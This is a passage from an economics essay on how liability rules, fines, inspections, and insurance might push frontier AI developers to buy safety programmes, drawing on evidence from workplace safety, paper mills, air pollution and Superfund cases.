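The underlying problem is general, and the worked example can show it. Suppose a bank uses the company's AI model to run its payments, and the 10 billion dollar loss from an accident would fall on the bank. The bank can cut whatever risk remains by 30% by paying staff 20 million dollars a year to check the model's work. It can't tell whether the developer has the safety programme, so the developer can't charge more for having it. The last column adds up the cost of the programme, the checks and the expected harm, in millions of dollars a year.

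| Rule | Developer buys the programme? | Bank checks? | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No liability | No | Yes | 160 |
| Strict liability, bank always compensated | Yes | No | 150 |
| Strict liability, but a careless bank gets nothing | Yes | Yes | 140 |
| Negligence | Yes | Yes | 140 |
| Certain fine of 60 million for lacking the programme, no liability | Yes | Yes | 140 |

If the bank is always compensated, it has no reason to check anything. Viscusi makes the same point about consumers in general, and notes that economists usually recommend combining strict liability with a rule that penalises careless victims. The fine does as well as the better liability rules because the money goes to the state, so the bank still bears its own losses and still checks. This advantage of fines is often overlooked in arguments about victims' compensation.

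When the loss falls on strangers, the bank has no reason to check unless it is also liable, and splitting the damages between the two companies may not get both to act. If a court splits them evenly, the programme saves the developer at most 50 million a year, which is exactly what it costs, so the developer gains nothing by buying it. The bank's checks pay for themselves only if the developer has not bought the programme. A rule that makes each company pay in full when it alone was careless would get both to act, but the court would have to work out what each should have done. This is hard for a frontier model, because the developer, the business that deploys it and the user all affect what it does.

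### Whether liability adds anything

The aircraft studies are part of a larger argument that product liability may not be worth having for many products. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that a firm whose products injure people loses sales, and that regulators often set safety standards as well, so liability may add little incentive to make products safer. They add that victims often receive compensation from their own insurers.

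The costs of product liability are easier to see. According to Polinsky and Shavell, it takes more than a dollar of legal expenses, on average, to move one dollar to the victim of a product accident. Under strict liability, the company in the worked example would buy the programme for 50 million a year and still expect to pay 100 million in damages for the remaining harm. Legal expenses would add at least another 100 million. The programme, the remaining harm and the legal expenses would together cost at least 250 million a year, compared with 200 million if there were no liability and no programme. Strict liability is worthwhile here only if legal expenses stay below 50 cents per dollar paid. They might well be lower per dollar for one enormous accident than for thousands of small ones. A negligence rule would also cost less in this example, as long as few victims sue a company that has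 the programme.

Broad trends give the sceptics some support. US deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from 21.65 in 1923 to 1.33 in 2008, and Viscusi finds no apparent link between falling accident rates and the surges in liability costs. He also cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, which found about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths outside traffic over two decades in states that put limits on liability. If this estimate and the one on device patents are both right, caps on damages reduced patenting as well as deaths, which is another reason not to treat patents as a measure of safety.

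Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that this evidence falls far short of showing that product liability is not worthwhile, and that Polinsky and Shavell had left out some of its benefits, such as giving injured people a way to hold the maker responsible. The first objection is strong, because the studies cover only a few kinds of product, and failing to find a benefit is different from showing that none exists. The later research on medical devices is also relevant to this objection. Lawsuits seem to have been followed by safer devices even though the FDA regulated them, but the measure of safety was rough.

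The effects of reputation and liability are also hard to separate. Lawsuits force companies to hand over internal documents, which provide some of what customers know about dangerous products, and news of a lawsuit can itself lower a company's share price. Viscusi and Joni Hersch studied 29 product liability suits and found that share prices fell when newspapers reported that a case was pending, before any court had ruled.

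Polinsky and Shavell concede that liability may be desirable where market forces and regulation are weak. Market forces and regulation are both fairly strong when a chatbot gives its own subscribers bad answers in a regulated field such as medicine. The market gives little protection to people who never bought the product, so the case for making companies liable for harm to them depends on how good the regulator is.

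## What inspections, fines and injury-based charges did in workplaces and factories

A regulator can stand in for lawsuits only if its inspections and fines change what companies do. The best evidence comes from workplaces and polluting factories, partly because officials there have sometimes chosen by lottery which sites to inspect. US workplaces also allow a comparison with liability. An American who is hurt at work generally can't sue the employer. Instead, the employer's insurance pays the medical bills and part of the lost wages, whoever was at fault, and the insurance should cost more for firms with more injuries. Most of the studies measured outcomes, counting injuries or broken rules, and only the research on air pollution also tracked when firms invested.

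A fine can deter the firm that receives it, which is called specific deterrence, and other firms that learn of it, which is called general deterrence. Suppose the company in the worked example and a rival both lack the 50 million dollar safety programme. The fine for lacking it is 250 million, and each firm thinks it has a 10% chance a year of being fined. Each therefore expects to lose 25 million a year and does without the programme. Then the authority fines the company. If the company now puts its yearly chance of a fine at 30%, it expects to lose 75 million a year and buys the programme, which is specific deterrence. If the rival hears of the fine, raises its own estimate to 30% and buys the programme too, that is general deterrence. If a hundred rivals reacted this way, a researcher who studied only the fined company would miss nearly all of the fine's effect.

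### What an inspection does to the workplace inspected

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety rules in just over half the US states and oversees state agencies in the rest. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of workplaces a year (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*). The average OSHA fine is about 5,000 dollars (Watson, 2025, *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*). Even if every inspection ended in a fine, an employer's expected fine would be under 50 dollars a year, less than the price of a guardrail.

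Even so, inspections reduce injuries. California's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. Inspections had no detectable effect on sales, employment, credit ratings or the chance of staying in business.

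The agency chose workplaces at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it chose from and had to build the comparison group themselves. That group might include workplaces that the agency picked but inspectors skipped. The US Department of Labor rated the study's evidence moderate for this reason.

Between 2001 and 2010, the federal regulator OSHA used lotteries to choose which of the most dangerous workplaces to inspect. This gave a cleaner test, because this time the researchers knew which workplaces had entered. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, covers 13,251 workplaces. Over four years, an inspection reduced the number of injuries that kept someone off work by about 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical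 significance.

A later paper by the same researchers, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), gave a larger figure. It estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. The longer period accounts for some of the difference. The earlier figure was also probably too low, because OSHA inspected 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery within the next three years anyway.

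On either figure, the inspections look cheap relative to the harm they avoided. Each cost OSHA about 3,400 dollars and avoided between 40,000 and 120,000 dollars of harm, based on the researchers' estimate of about 50,000 dollars per serious injury. This comparison leaves out what employers spent on making the workplace safer, which none of these studies measured.

Since the expected fine is so small, inspections must work through something besides the threat of a fine. An inspector orders repairs and may point out a danger the manager had overlooked. Watson compared fined plants with similar plants that were inspected but not fined. Plants fined less than 100 dollars per worker grew by about 5% relative to the unfined plants and were half as likely to close. Watson's explanation is that they had neglected cheap fixes that paid for themselves, such as laundering clothes contaminated with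 lead. Plants fined more than 100 dollars per worker were about 70% more likely to close, which Watson attributes to hazards that are expensive to remove.

### Inspections with and without a penalty

Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections*, used injury records from single-site manufacturers in Pennsylvania to compare inspections that ended in a fine with those that did not. Inspections with fines were followed by 19 to 24% fewer injuries a year for two years. Inspections without fines had no such effect, and neither kind had this effect at plants with fewer than 20 or more than 250 workers.

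Two of the Pennsylvania researchers, Gray and Mendeloff, had earlier found that the effect was shrinking. The table includes their estimates from *The Declining Effects of Osha Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries, 1979–1998* (2005).

| Period | Source | Fall in injuries after an inspection with a penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1979–85 | Gray and Mendeloff | 19% |
| 1987–91 | Gray and Mendeloff | 11% |
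| 1992–98 | Gray and Mendeloff | 1%, which could be chance |
| 1998–2005 | Haviland and colleagues | 19 to 24% a year for two years |

Gray and Mendeloff could not fully explain the decline. The effect disappeared for most of a decade and then returned at full strength, which is a reason to be careful about applying a single estimate to a new industry.

The wider literature mostly agrees that penalties reduce injuries. Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) screened 11,947 references and kept 43 studies for *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement*. The Institute for Work & Health's announcement of the results, *Health and safety inspections with penalties effectively reduce work injuries*, reports strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and that inspections without them do not. Mischke, Verbeek and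 colleagues were less sure in their review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*. They thought it unclear how well inspections work and asked for randomised trials.

Inspectors fine only plants where they find something wrong, so the fined plants are also the ones with dangers to remove. Injuries might have fallen just as much if inspectors had ordered the same repairs without fining anyone. The lotteries can't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the repairs, because they decided only which plants were inspected.

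The institute also concluded from the review that specific deterrence works much better than general deterrence, which it defined as the mere possibility of an inspection. A less than 1% chance of a 5,000 dollar fine is a weak threat, so employers understandably ignore it. A large fine that everyone in the trade hears about might deter them.

### What one firm's fine does to the others

Paper mills are useful for studying enforcement because each large mill in the United States must report its water pollution every month, so regulators learn of most violations from the mills' own reports. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) covers 217 mills under 23 regulators from 1988 to 1996. The regulators recorded 423 violations and imposed 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

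Shimshack and Ward estimated that the violation rate across a whole state fell by about two thirds in the year after a fine. Nearly all of this was general deterrence, meaning the effect common to every mill in the state, which alone reduced violations by 64%. Adding the extra effect on the fined mill brought the estimate to 67%. By the second year the common effect had faded to 27%. Formal orders and notices of violation, which carried no payment, had no detectable effect on any mill. This suggests that regulators who rely on written warnings, as the UK's data protection regulator largely did, may deter few violations.

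A regulator may fine a mill after an unusually bad spell that would have ended anyway, and the improvement could then be mistaken for deterrence. Shimshack and Ward partly address this by showing that bad spells rarely lasted more than three months, while fines came on average more than five months after the violation. But only eight of the 23 regulators fined anyone for these violations, so the estimate depends on a few states. The mills also reported their own pollution figures, though managers risked prison for falsifying them and the figures looked much the same whether or not an inspector was present.

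Regulators can also publicize fines. From May 2009, OSHA's regional offices sent a press release to local newspapers and the trade press whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was 40,000 dollars in most regions. OSHA didn't announce the rule. A workplace fined 41,000 dollars is much like one fined 39,000, except that OSHA issued a press release about it, so comparing workplaces just above and just below the cutoff separates the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine.

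*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) found that one press release improved other workplaces' compliance as much as 210 extra inspections would. An earlier draft (Johnson 2017) put the figure at 40 or more, so it depends a lot on how one converts the effect into inspections. In the draft, violations fell by 73% at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, and serious accidents there also became rarer.

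The draft also shows that workplaces improved only in areas where unions were strong, whether or not the workplaces themselves were unionized. Johnson concludes that employers feared their own workers, who could use the news to demand safer conditions or more pay. Unions have since lost power and many local newspapers are struggling. The American Economic Association notes in its summary of the research that both trends might weaken the policy.

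Unpublicised inspections seem to improve safety only within the inspected company. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) again used the federal lottery, but looked at workplaces OSHA had not chosen. Serious injuries fell by 2.2% at other sites of the same firm, and by 7.7% at those in the same OSHA region. There was no detectable effect on neighbouring firms. A company has reason to fix the same faults at its other sites, since OSHA can move those sites up the inspection list after a grave violation and can treat the same fault at another site as a repeat offence.

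### Penalties that rise for repeat offenders

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps fines for air pollution low at first and raises them for plants it has marked as "high priority violators". Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), in a working paper version of *Escalation of Scrutiny*, describe a Texas refinery that had committed only minor violations until 2011, when someone closed a valve that should have stayed open, causing a benzene leak. The refinery went on the priority list, and when it had a minor release in 2012 much like the earlier ones, the fine was twice as large. It received further fines until it had made two investments in pollution control, and it came off the list in 2013.

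Blundell and colleagues had records of inspections, fines and investments for virtually every plant in the most polluting industries from 2007 to 2013, and used the plants' choices to estimate what each outcome cost a plant. Being on the priority list was equivalent to a fine of 10,900 dollars every quarter, on top of any actual fines. Investing in pollution control was equivalent to a fine of 480,000 dollars. Being on the list would take eleven years to cost a plant that much, so the threat of larger fines must provide much of the incentive to invest.

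The published version of *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates that pollution damage would be 164% higher if regulators collected the same total in fines but did not escalate them for repeat offenders. Without escalation, holding pollution at its current level would take 519% more in fines. Both estimates come from a model of how plants decide, not from a state that abolished escalation. In the working paper, making the existing escalation steeper changed little.

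In the worked example, escalation makes smaller fines effective, but only after the company has been caught. Suppose an audit has a 20% chance each year of finding that the programme is missing, and the first fine is 50 million dollars. The company expects to lose 10 million a year, less than the programme costs, so it doesn't buy. Once caught, it faces an audit every year and a 60 million fine each time until it has the programme. That is more than the programme costs, so it buys at once. Without escalation, it would take a standing threat of a 250 million fine to make the company buy.

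But the company goes without the programme for about five years on average before anyone catches it. At a 2% yearly chance, the 10 billion dollar accident has roughly a one in ten chance of happening in that time. The EPA can wait because most early violations do limited harm. A regulator worried about catastrophes would have to make the first fine large.

### A charge for every injury

Workers' compensation makes employers pay for injuries but lets them choose how to prevent them. Leeth (2012), in *OSHA's Role in Promoting Occupational Safety and Health*, describes it as an exchange in which employers accept strict liability and workers give up the right to sue. Most US states had adopted it by 1920 and all of them by 1948. Before a state adopted it, an injured worker had to prove negligence, and the employer could escape liability by showing that a fellow worker had caused the accident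 or that the danger was a normal part of the job.

Leeth argues that the incentives from insurance, lawsuits and the higher wages paid for dangerous jobs "swamp" those from OSHA. A rough calculation supports this. OSHA and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections in 2016. If every inspection had led to a 5,000-dollar fine, the fines would have totaled 375 million dollars that year. The United States had about 1.2 million serious workplace injuries in 2005, which at 50,000 dollars each would have cost 60 billion. If insurance passed a quarter of that on to employers, they would pay 15 billion, forty times the fines.

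The gap is just as wide for a single employer. On the same assumption, one serious injury costs it 12,500 dollars, more than it would expect to pay in fines over 250 years.

Workers' compensation also seems to improve safety more than inspections do. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, cites an estimate that it reduces workplace deaths by 22%. If each year's inspections reached a new 1% of workplaces and cut injuries there by 9% for five years, injuries across the country would be about 0.5% lower. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because inspectors go to dangerous workplaces and the 0.5% leaves out the deterrent effect on workplaces that aren't inspected, but the difference is still very large. The 22% is harder to check than the lottery results, because every state has had workers' compensation since 1948, which leaves no state without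 it for comparison.

Employers can reduce a charge per injury without preventing any injuries. An employer with ten serious injuries a year saves $12,500 by preventing one, and the same amount by talking one worker out of filing a claim. OSHA has the same problem when it uses injury rates to decide which workplaces to inspect. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that firms with low rates may be reporting inaccurately, or may have hazards that haven't yet caused grave harm.

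This makes falling injury counts hard to interpret. US rates fell in the early and mid-1990s, and Conway and Svenson (1998), in *Occupational injury and illness rates, 1992–96*, credit both reforms that legislators passed because workers' compensation payments had risen and more attention to hazards from unions, employers and insurers. But some of the fall could have come from workers no longer filing claims for their injuries. The California inspection study has the same problem because it used claims to count injuries. Deaths are much harder to hide, which is a reason to trust the 22% estimate more than one based on minor injuries.

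The charge is also a weak incentive in some cases. Leeth notes that small firms face weaker financial incentives than large ones, and state laws often cap what an injured worker can receive. The charge works worst for diseases. If a solvent makes a worker ill twenty years later, the employer's premium doesn't reflect the danger today, and the worker may have had several employers by then. Leeth would therefore have OSHA concentrate on dangers that workers can't see for themselves and leave visible ones mostly to insurance and wages.

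### How much certainty and severity each mattered

The workplace evidence favours penalties that are more certain. Charges that follow almost every reported injury appear to have done more than fines that reach fewer than one workplace in a hundred. A good part of the difference, though, is that the charges are also much larger in total.

Among paper mills, a fine in the state in the past year cut violations by about two thirds. A fine 1% larger cut them by only a further 0.11%, which implies that doubling a fine would cut them by about 7%. On these figures, a regulator would prevent many more violations by fining one mill $48,000 in each of two years than by fining one mill $96,000 once.

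That comparison is less reliable than it looks because there were only 24 fines, from 500 to 600,000 dollars, and the estimated effect of a fine's size comes mostly from the difference between no fine and some fine. Shimshack and Ward assumed that each additional dollar has less effect than the last, but they had too little data to test that assumption. The study is good evidence that a regulator who never fines has little influence, but weak evidence on how large fines should be.

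Making a penalty certain doesn't help if it is too small. The mills' average penalty of 48,000 dollars, like the UK's old maximum fine for data breaches, is so far below the cost of a 50 million dollar programme that the company would ignore the rule even if it had to pay every year.

### Which conditions hold for AI developers

Frontier developers resemble the paper mills more than ordinary workplaces, because an authority could visit every one of them each year. The law required regulators to inspect every large mill at least once a year, and the mills averaged 1.1 inspections. At that level, one more inspection had much less effect than one more fine. The mill regulators' formal notices had no visible effect, and an AI authority that visited every developer but then sent only letters would be in the same position.

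With few firms, general deterrence is easier to achieve but less useful. Every developer would hear of a rival's fine the same day, with or without a press release. But a fine on one of five developers can influence only the other four, while an OSHA press release reaches every similar workplace in the district. The figure of 210 inspections therefore doesn't carry over to AI. Johnson and colleagues also advise using machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect, which they estimate could prevent up to twice as many injuries on the same budget. That advice doesn't carry over either, because an authority that can visit every developer doesn't need to choose among them. It would need to choose which models and safety measures to examine, and should likewise pick those where a visit is most likely to change something.

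The leading AI companies also employ thousands of people, while Haviland and colleagues found no effect at plants with more than 250 workers. Large companies may already have safety staff who would have found whatever an inspector finds. But the mills were large too, and they responded to fines, so size alone doesn't prevent a firm from responding to enforcement.

A charge per injury would transfer poorly to AI, because it depends on injuries being frequent enough for an insurer to tell a careful firm from a careless one, and catastrophes are too rare for that. An authority could charge for smaller events, such as security failures or dangerous behaviour during tests, but usually only the developer would know about them, and the charge would give it a financial reason to hide them. The arrangement used for the mills may be a better model. The company reports regularly and pays for exceeding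 the limit, and its managers can face criminal charges if the reports are false. That requires a limit as clear as a monthly quantity of waste in the water, and there is no agreed number of that kind for how dangerous an AI model is.

An OSHA inspector can see a missing guardrail, and some of the benefit of inspections seems to come from pointing out problems that managers had missed. An AI inspector will rarely be able to do that for a frontier developer, which knows its own model best. But an inspector who visits all the developers might learn which precautions work at one company and press the others to adopt them, as far as trade secrets allow.

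Publicity may transfer to AI better than the other tools. In Johnson's study, it worked through employees who could make trouble for their employer. Skilled AI researchers could also put pressure on a developer, because they are scarce and can leave for a rival. Watson found that heavily fined plants had to pay new hires 4.4% more. If that held for a developer that spends $1 billion a year on new staff, a damaging fine would add $44 million a year to its pay bill, almost the price of the programme. It is unknown whether researchers would react like factory workers. Many hold shares in their employer, and withholding safety tests doesn't put them at risk of injury at work.

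## When the harm is larger than the firm can pay

Few workplace injuries cost more than the employer owns, but the 10 billion dollar accident in the worked example would bankrupt most companies, and a bankrupt company pays its victims only what it has left. A company with too few assets to pay the damages it may owe is called judgment-proof. The damages it can't pay give it no reason to take care.

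Summers analysed the problem in *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), assuming that firms are risk neutral and have no insurance. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, added insurance and people who dislike risk. His simplest example is someone with 30,000 dollars, who will treat a liability of 100,000 dollars exactly like one of 30,000. Under strict liability, a firm with assets *A* therefore chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise

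*x* + *p*(*x*) × (the smaller of *A* and *H*)

Once the harm *H* exceeds the firm's assets, it drops out of the firm's decision.

Suppose the company in the worked example has 2 billion dollars. The safety programme prevents 100 million a year in expected harm but saves the company only 1% of 2 billion, or 20 million. The programme costs 50 million, so the company declines it. The company would make the same choice if the accident did 1 trillion dollars of harm.

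Negligence works better than strict liability here. A careful company owes nothing under negligence, so the programme removes its entire 2% chance of ruin rather than half of it. The company would buy the programme if its assets exceeded 2.5 billion, compared with 5 billion under strict liability. With 2 billion, it would decline under both rules.

Judgment-proof firms also do too much of a dangerous activity. Shavell's example is an electricity company with 100 million dollars that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage. In the worked example, the activity brings in 120 million a year and does 200 million of expected harm without the programme. The company with 2 billion expects to pay only 40 million of that, so it makes 80 million a year from an activity whose expected harm exceeds its earnings by 80 million a year.

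### Spending too much near bankruptcy

Shavell assumed that care takes effort, not money. Beard's *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990) showed that when care costs money, a firm that might go bankrupt can take either too little care or too much. Miceli and Segerson's *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (2002) explains that this happens because each dollar the firm spends on care is a dollar its victims can't collect if an accident bankrupts it. If the chance of such an accident is *p*, a dollar of care costs the firm only 1 − *p* dollars on average, and the victims bear the rest.

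This discount is tiny for rare disasters. At a 1% chance of an accident, the 50 million dollar programme effectively costs the company 49.5 million. Miceli and Segerson's model implies that a firm overspends only if the money it has left after paying for care is more than (1 − *p*) times the harm. The firm must therefore be able to pay more than 99% of the harm if the chance of an accident is 1%, but only more than 70% if the chance is 30%. Beard's result therefore matters for firms that have frequent accidents and can nearly pay for them, but hardly at all for a company with 2 billion dollars that risks a 10 billion dollar catastrophe.

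Miceli and Segerson also show that when lawsuits are costly, a small firm may spend just enough on care that its remaining assets are not worth suing for. Paying the same money to its shareholders would protect the firm equally well without making anyone safer, though courts can sometimes reclaim such payments.

### Why the fine need not grow with the harm

The earlier fine of 250 million, with a 20% yearly chance of detection, still leads the company with 2 billion dollars to buy the programme. The fine adds an average of 50 million a year to the 20 million in damages that the programme would save.

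More generally, if a precaution costs *c* a year and the authority has a chance *d* of noticing its absence, a fine above

*c* / *d*

is enough even without any help from liability. The harm doesn't appear in this formula. Whether the accident would cost 10 billion or 1 trillion, the fine has only to make breaking the rule more expensive than following it. Damages have to match the harm because the company uses them to work out how much care is worth taking. With a fine, the authority has already worked that out.

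The company must still be able to pay the fine. At a 1% chance of detection, the formula gives a fine of 5 billion, which is more than the company has. If liability adds no deterrence, the authority would have to catch the company in at least one year out of forty for a fine it can pay to be enough. This is another argument against combining rare inspections with huge fines, since that policy fails to deter poorer firms.

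A fine also has to come while the firm can still pay it. In 1973 Allied Chemical, a large American company, handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm run by two former Allied employees. Both companies were illegally discharging Kepone into the James River. The EPA fined Life Sciences 3.8 million dollars, which the firm never paid. It was worth 32 dollars at the time of the fine, according to *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999).

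A rule that is expensive to follow needs a large fine to deter violations, even if the harm is small. If a law made an AI developer delay a model for safety tests and the delay cost it 5 billion dollars in sales, the fine would have to exceed 5 billion dollars even if the authority were certain to notice an early release.

A drawback of fines is that the authority must know what to require. Suppose the company's engineers know of a further precaution that costs 10 million a year and cuts the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.8%. It would prevent 20 million a year in expected harm, so a company that had to pay for all the harm would buy it. The company with 2 billion would save only 4 million a year in expected liability, so it doesn't. The authority can't fine it for lacking a precaution that no official has thought of. If the authority instead requires a programme that doesn't work, the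 company will spend 50 million a year on it without reducing the risk.

Fines also let the company do too much of the activity. After buying the programme, it expects to pay only 20 million of the 100 million in harm that remains each year, so it makes a profit of 50 million and stays in business. Shavell considers criminal penalties as another remedy. The threat of prison can deter managers whose company has no more assets to lose, but prison is expensive for society.

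### Evidence from polluters

A US Supreme Court ruling provides the best test of the theory. Under the Superfund law, the EPA can make companies pay to clean up toxic sites they helped create. The average cleanup costs $43 million, but the EPA claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the EPA recovered only a fraction of the money.

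When a subsidiary can't pay, the EPA may try to make its parent company pay instead. Some regional courts used to allow this if the parent controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. In 1998, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court limited this liability to parents that had directly operated the polluting plant. The ruling gave parents new protection in some regions but changed little where courts had already taken the narrower view.

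Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two kinds of region, including plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, the plants whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. The protected plants didn't produce more or employ more people, so the extra waste didn't come from growth.

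The plants also did less to prevent pollution. Changes to the production process that reduce waste, such as modifying equipment, fell by 15 to 17%. Changes to operating practices, such as better record keeping, stayed the same. These figures are a closer measure of safety spending than most evidence on liability, though they track what plants did and not how much they spent. Shares in the parents with the most at stake rose by about 1% around the Supreme Court hearing, so investors seem to have valued the protection before any plant changed its behaviour.

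The extra pollution and the lack of prevention were concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts, as the theory predicts. A general loosening of environmental standards would not obviously produce that pattern. But the effect was modest and concerned routine waste. A parent company that would trim its spending on landfill might still take care to avoid an explosion that would destroy the plant.

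Companies can also limit in advance how much they could lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers that make workers ill many years later, when a small firm may no longer exist. They found that between 1967 and 1980, especially many small firms entered US industries with high potential liability for such illnesses. They took this as a sign that large companies were handing dangerous work to small ones, as Allied Chemical did with Kepone. The evidence is indirect, because a new small firm in a dangerous industry may not have taken over work from a large one.

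Lee and Bansal (2024), in *Sweeping it under the rug*, examined 7,400 sites belonging to the 67 largest US chemical groups and concluded that the groups place their dirtiest activities in subsidiaries far below the parent. One additional layer of hierarchy was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. This correlation could have other explanations. For example, a group might have many layers because it bought older, dirtier companies and kept them separate.

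Strict liability may still reduce accidents overall. Many US states have their own versions of the Superfund law, and the number that imposed strict liability under them rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995, while the others relied on negligence. But when Alberini and Austin compared injuries from chemical spills in the two groups, they at first found more than twice as many in the states with strict liability. The gap was still about 40% after they allowed for fixed differences between states.

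But states with many spills were also more likely to adopt strict liability. When Alberini and Austin modelled that choice, the result reversed, and strict liability was associated with roughly half as many injuries. This correction is fragile because it used a state's past spills to predict its choice of law, and past spills also help to predict future ones. Another of their estimates, based only on states with strict liability, suggests a smaller effect, with injuries falling by about 10% in five years under the law.

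Small firms seem to have responded less to strict liability. In *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (1998), Alberini and Austin found that small firms caused a disproportionate share of acid, ammonia and chlorine spills in states with strict liability, but found no such pattern for certain solvents. Their published article, *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002), concluded that strict liability reduces the number and severity of spills, but that small firms may have specialised in riskier work in the states that adopted it. The number of small firms had not necessarily grown, which is a reason to doubt that large companies were widely creating them to escape liability.

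### Whether frontier developers could pay

The largest AI developers are much richer than most chemical companies. OpenAI was worth 852 billion dollars in March 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO*, 2026), and in June it was aiming for a value of up to 1 trillion dollars in its public offering (The Business Times, *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic had already filed to go public, and The Straits Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI files for IPO after Anthropic* (2026) expected a "trio of trillion-dollar listings", presumably including Anthropic's. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about 100 billion dollars in 2024 and ended that year with about 95 billion in cash and securities.

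A company's value is what investors will pay for its future profits, and a disaster could destroy much of that value. The table shows how much of a loss victims could recover from Alphabet's cash alone, from OpenAI if it kept its March 2026 value, and from OpenAI if the accident wiped out 90% of that value.

| Loss | Alphabet's cash (95 billion) | OpenAI at full value (852 billion) | OpenAI after a 90% fall (85 billion) |
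| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | All | All | All |
| 100 billion | 95% | All | 85% |
| 1 trillion | 9.5% | 85% | 8.5% |

Any of these companies could pay for a 1 billion dollar loss. Alphabet could cover the rest of a 100 billion dollar loss from its profits within a month or so, but a 1 trillion dollar loss would take about ten years of profits at the 2024 rate. OpenAI would have to sell new shares or parts of its business, and few investors would buy into a company that had just caused a catastrophe. OpenAI had no debt in June 2026 and only 46 million dollars of capital spending a quarter (Dina 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*). Without debt, victims would not have to share with lenders. The low capital spending suggests that other companies own most of the computers OpenAI uses, so a court would find little equipment to sell, and those suppliers might also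 have claims for broken contracts.

Corporate structure also affects how much victims can recover. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies, so the larger firms that have invested in them would normally lose no more than their shares. Google is a subsidiary of Alphabet, but it holds most of the group's business, so victims who sued Google could reach most of the group's wealth. Any of these developers could limit its losses by moving a dangerous project into a subsidiary with little money, unless a court made the parent pay.

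A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has plenty to lose even if it could never pay for the worst case. Shavell's model supports this, since care rises with the assets at stake. If a company worth 852 billion dollars risked a 1 trillion dollar accident, cutting the chance by one percentage point would be worth 8.5 billion dollars a year to its owners, so they would buy the 50 million dollar programme. If the accident would destroy 90% of the company's value through lost customers, liability could take only the remaining 10%. The owners would still lose everything and have as strong a reason to avoid the accident, but only a tenth of that reason would come from liability.

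This reply holds only for cheap precautions. Suppose delaying a model would cost a developer 10 billion dollars and cut the chance of a 10 trillion dollar disaster by 0.2 percentage points. The delay would prevent 20 billion dollars of expected harm but reduce the owners' expected losses by only 1.7 billion dollars, so they would release the model on schedule. Much of what safety advocates ask of frontier developers, such as holding back a model that might be dangerous, is expensive.

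A developer can also lose value without an accident, by falling behind its rivals, and it then has less to lose from a gamble. Akey and Appel found that parent companies close to financial distress drove much of the extra pollution, as did firms whose executives gained more from a volatile share price. The second finding is a concern for AI because the industry pays many of its staff in shares. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that owners may expect a government bailout and that founders in young industries tend to be overconfident.

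The argument about having a lot to lose does not apply to small developers. A start-up with 50 million dollars that adapts a powerful model for a risky use has almost nothing at stake compared with the harm it could do. If the law held only the business that deploys a model liable, large developers would have a reason to leave the riskiest uses to firms like this one. A fine would not solve the problem either, because the start-up could afford neither the safety programme nor the 250 million dollar penalty for lacking it. The authority would need the power to stop the start-up from releasing its product.

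## Insurance, bonds and liability shared across an industry

A regulator can forbid the product of a firm too poor to pay for a catastrophe, but a milder rule lets the firm operate if there is a way to cover the damage. The law can require the firm to buy insurance or to post a bond, which is money put up in advance by the firm or by a guarantor it pays. The law can also make the firm's rivals pay whatever the firm cannot. Whoever stands to lose the money has a reason to monitor the firm, though not all of them do.

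Insurance can reduce safety spending, because a firm has less reason to prevent accidents that its insurer pays for. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose the company with 2 billion dollars is strictly liable for the 10 billion dollar accident, and the law requires it to insure against the full amount at a premium equal to the insurer's expected payout. The figures are in millions of dollars a year.

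| Insurance | Company's cost without the programme | Company's cost with it | Does it buy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 | 70 | No |
| Full cover, and the insurer checks for the programme | 200 | 150 | Yes |
| Full cover at one price for everyone | 200 | 250 | No |

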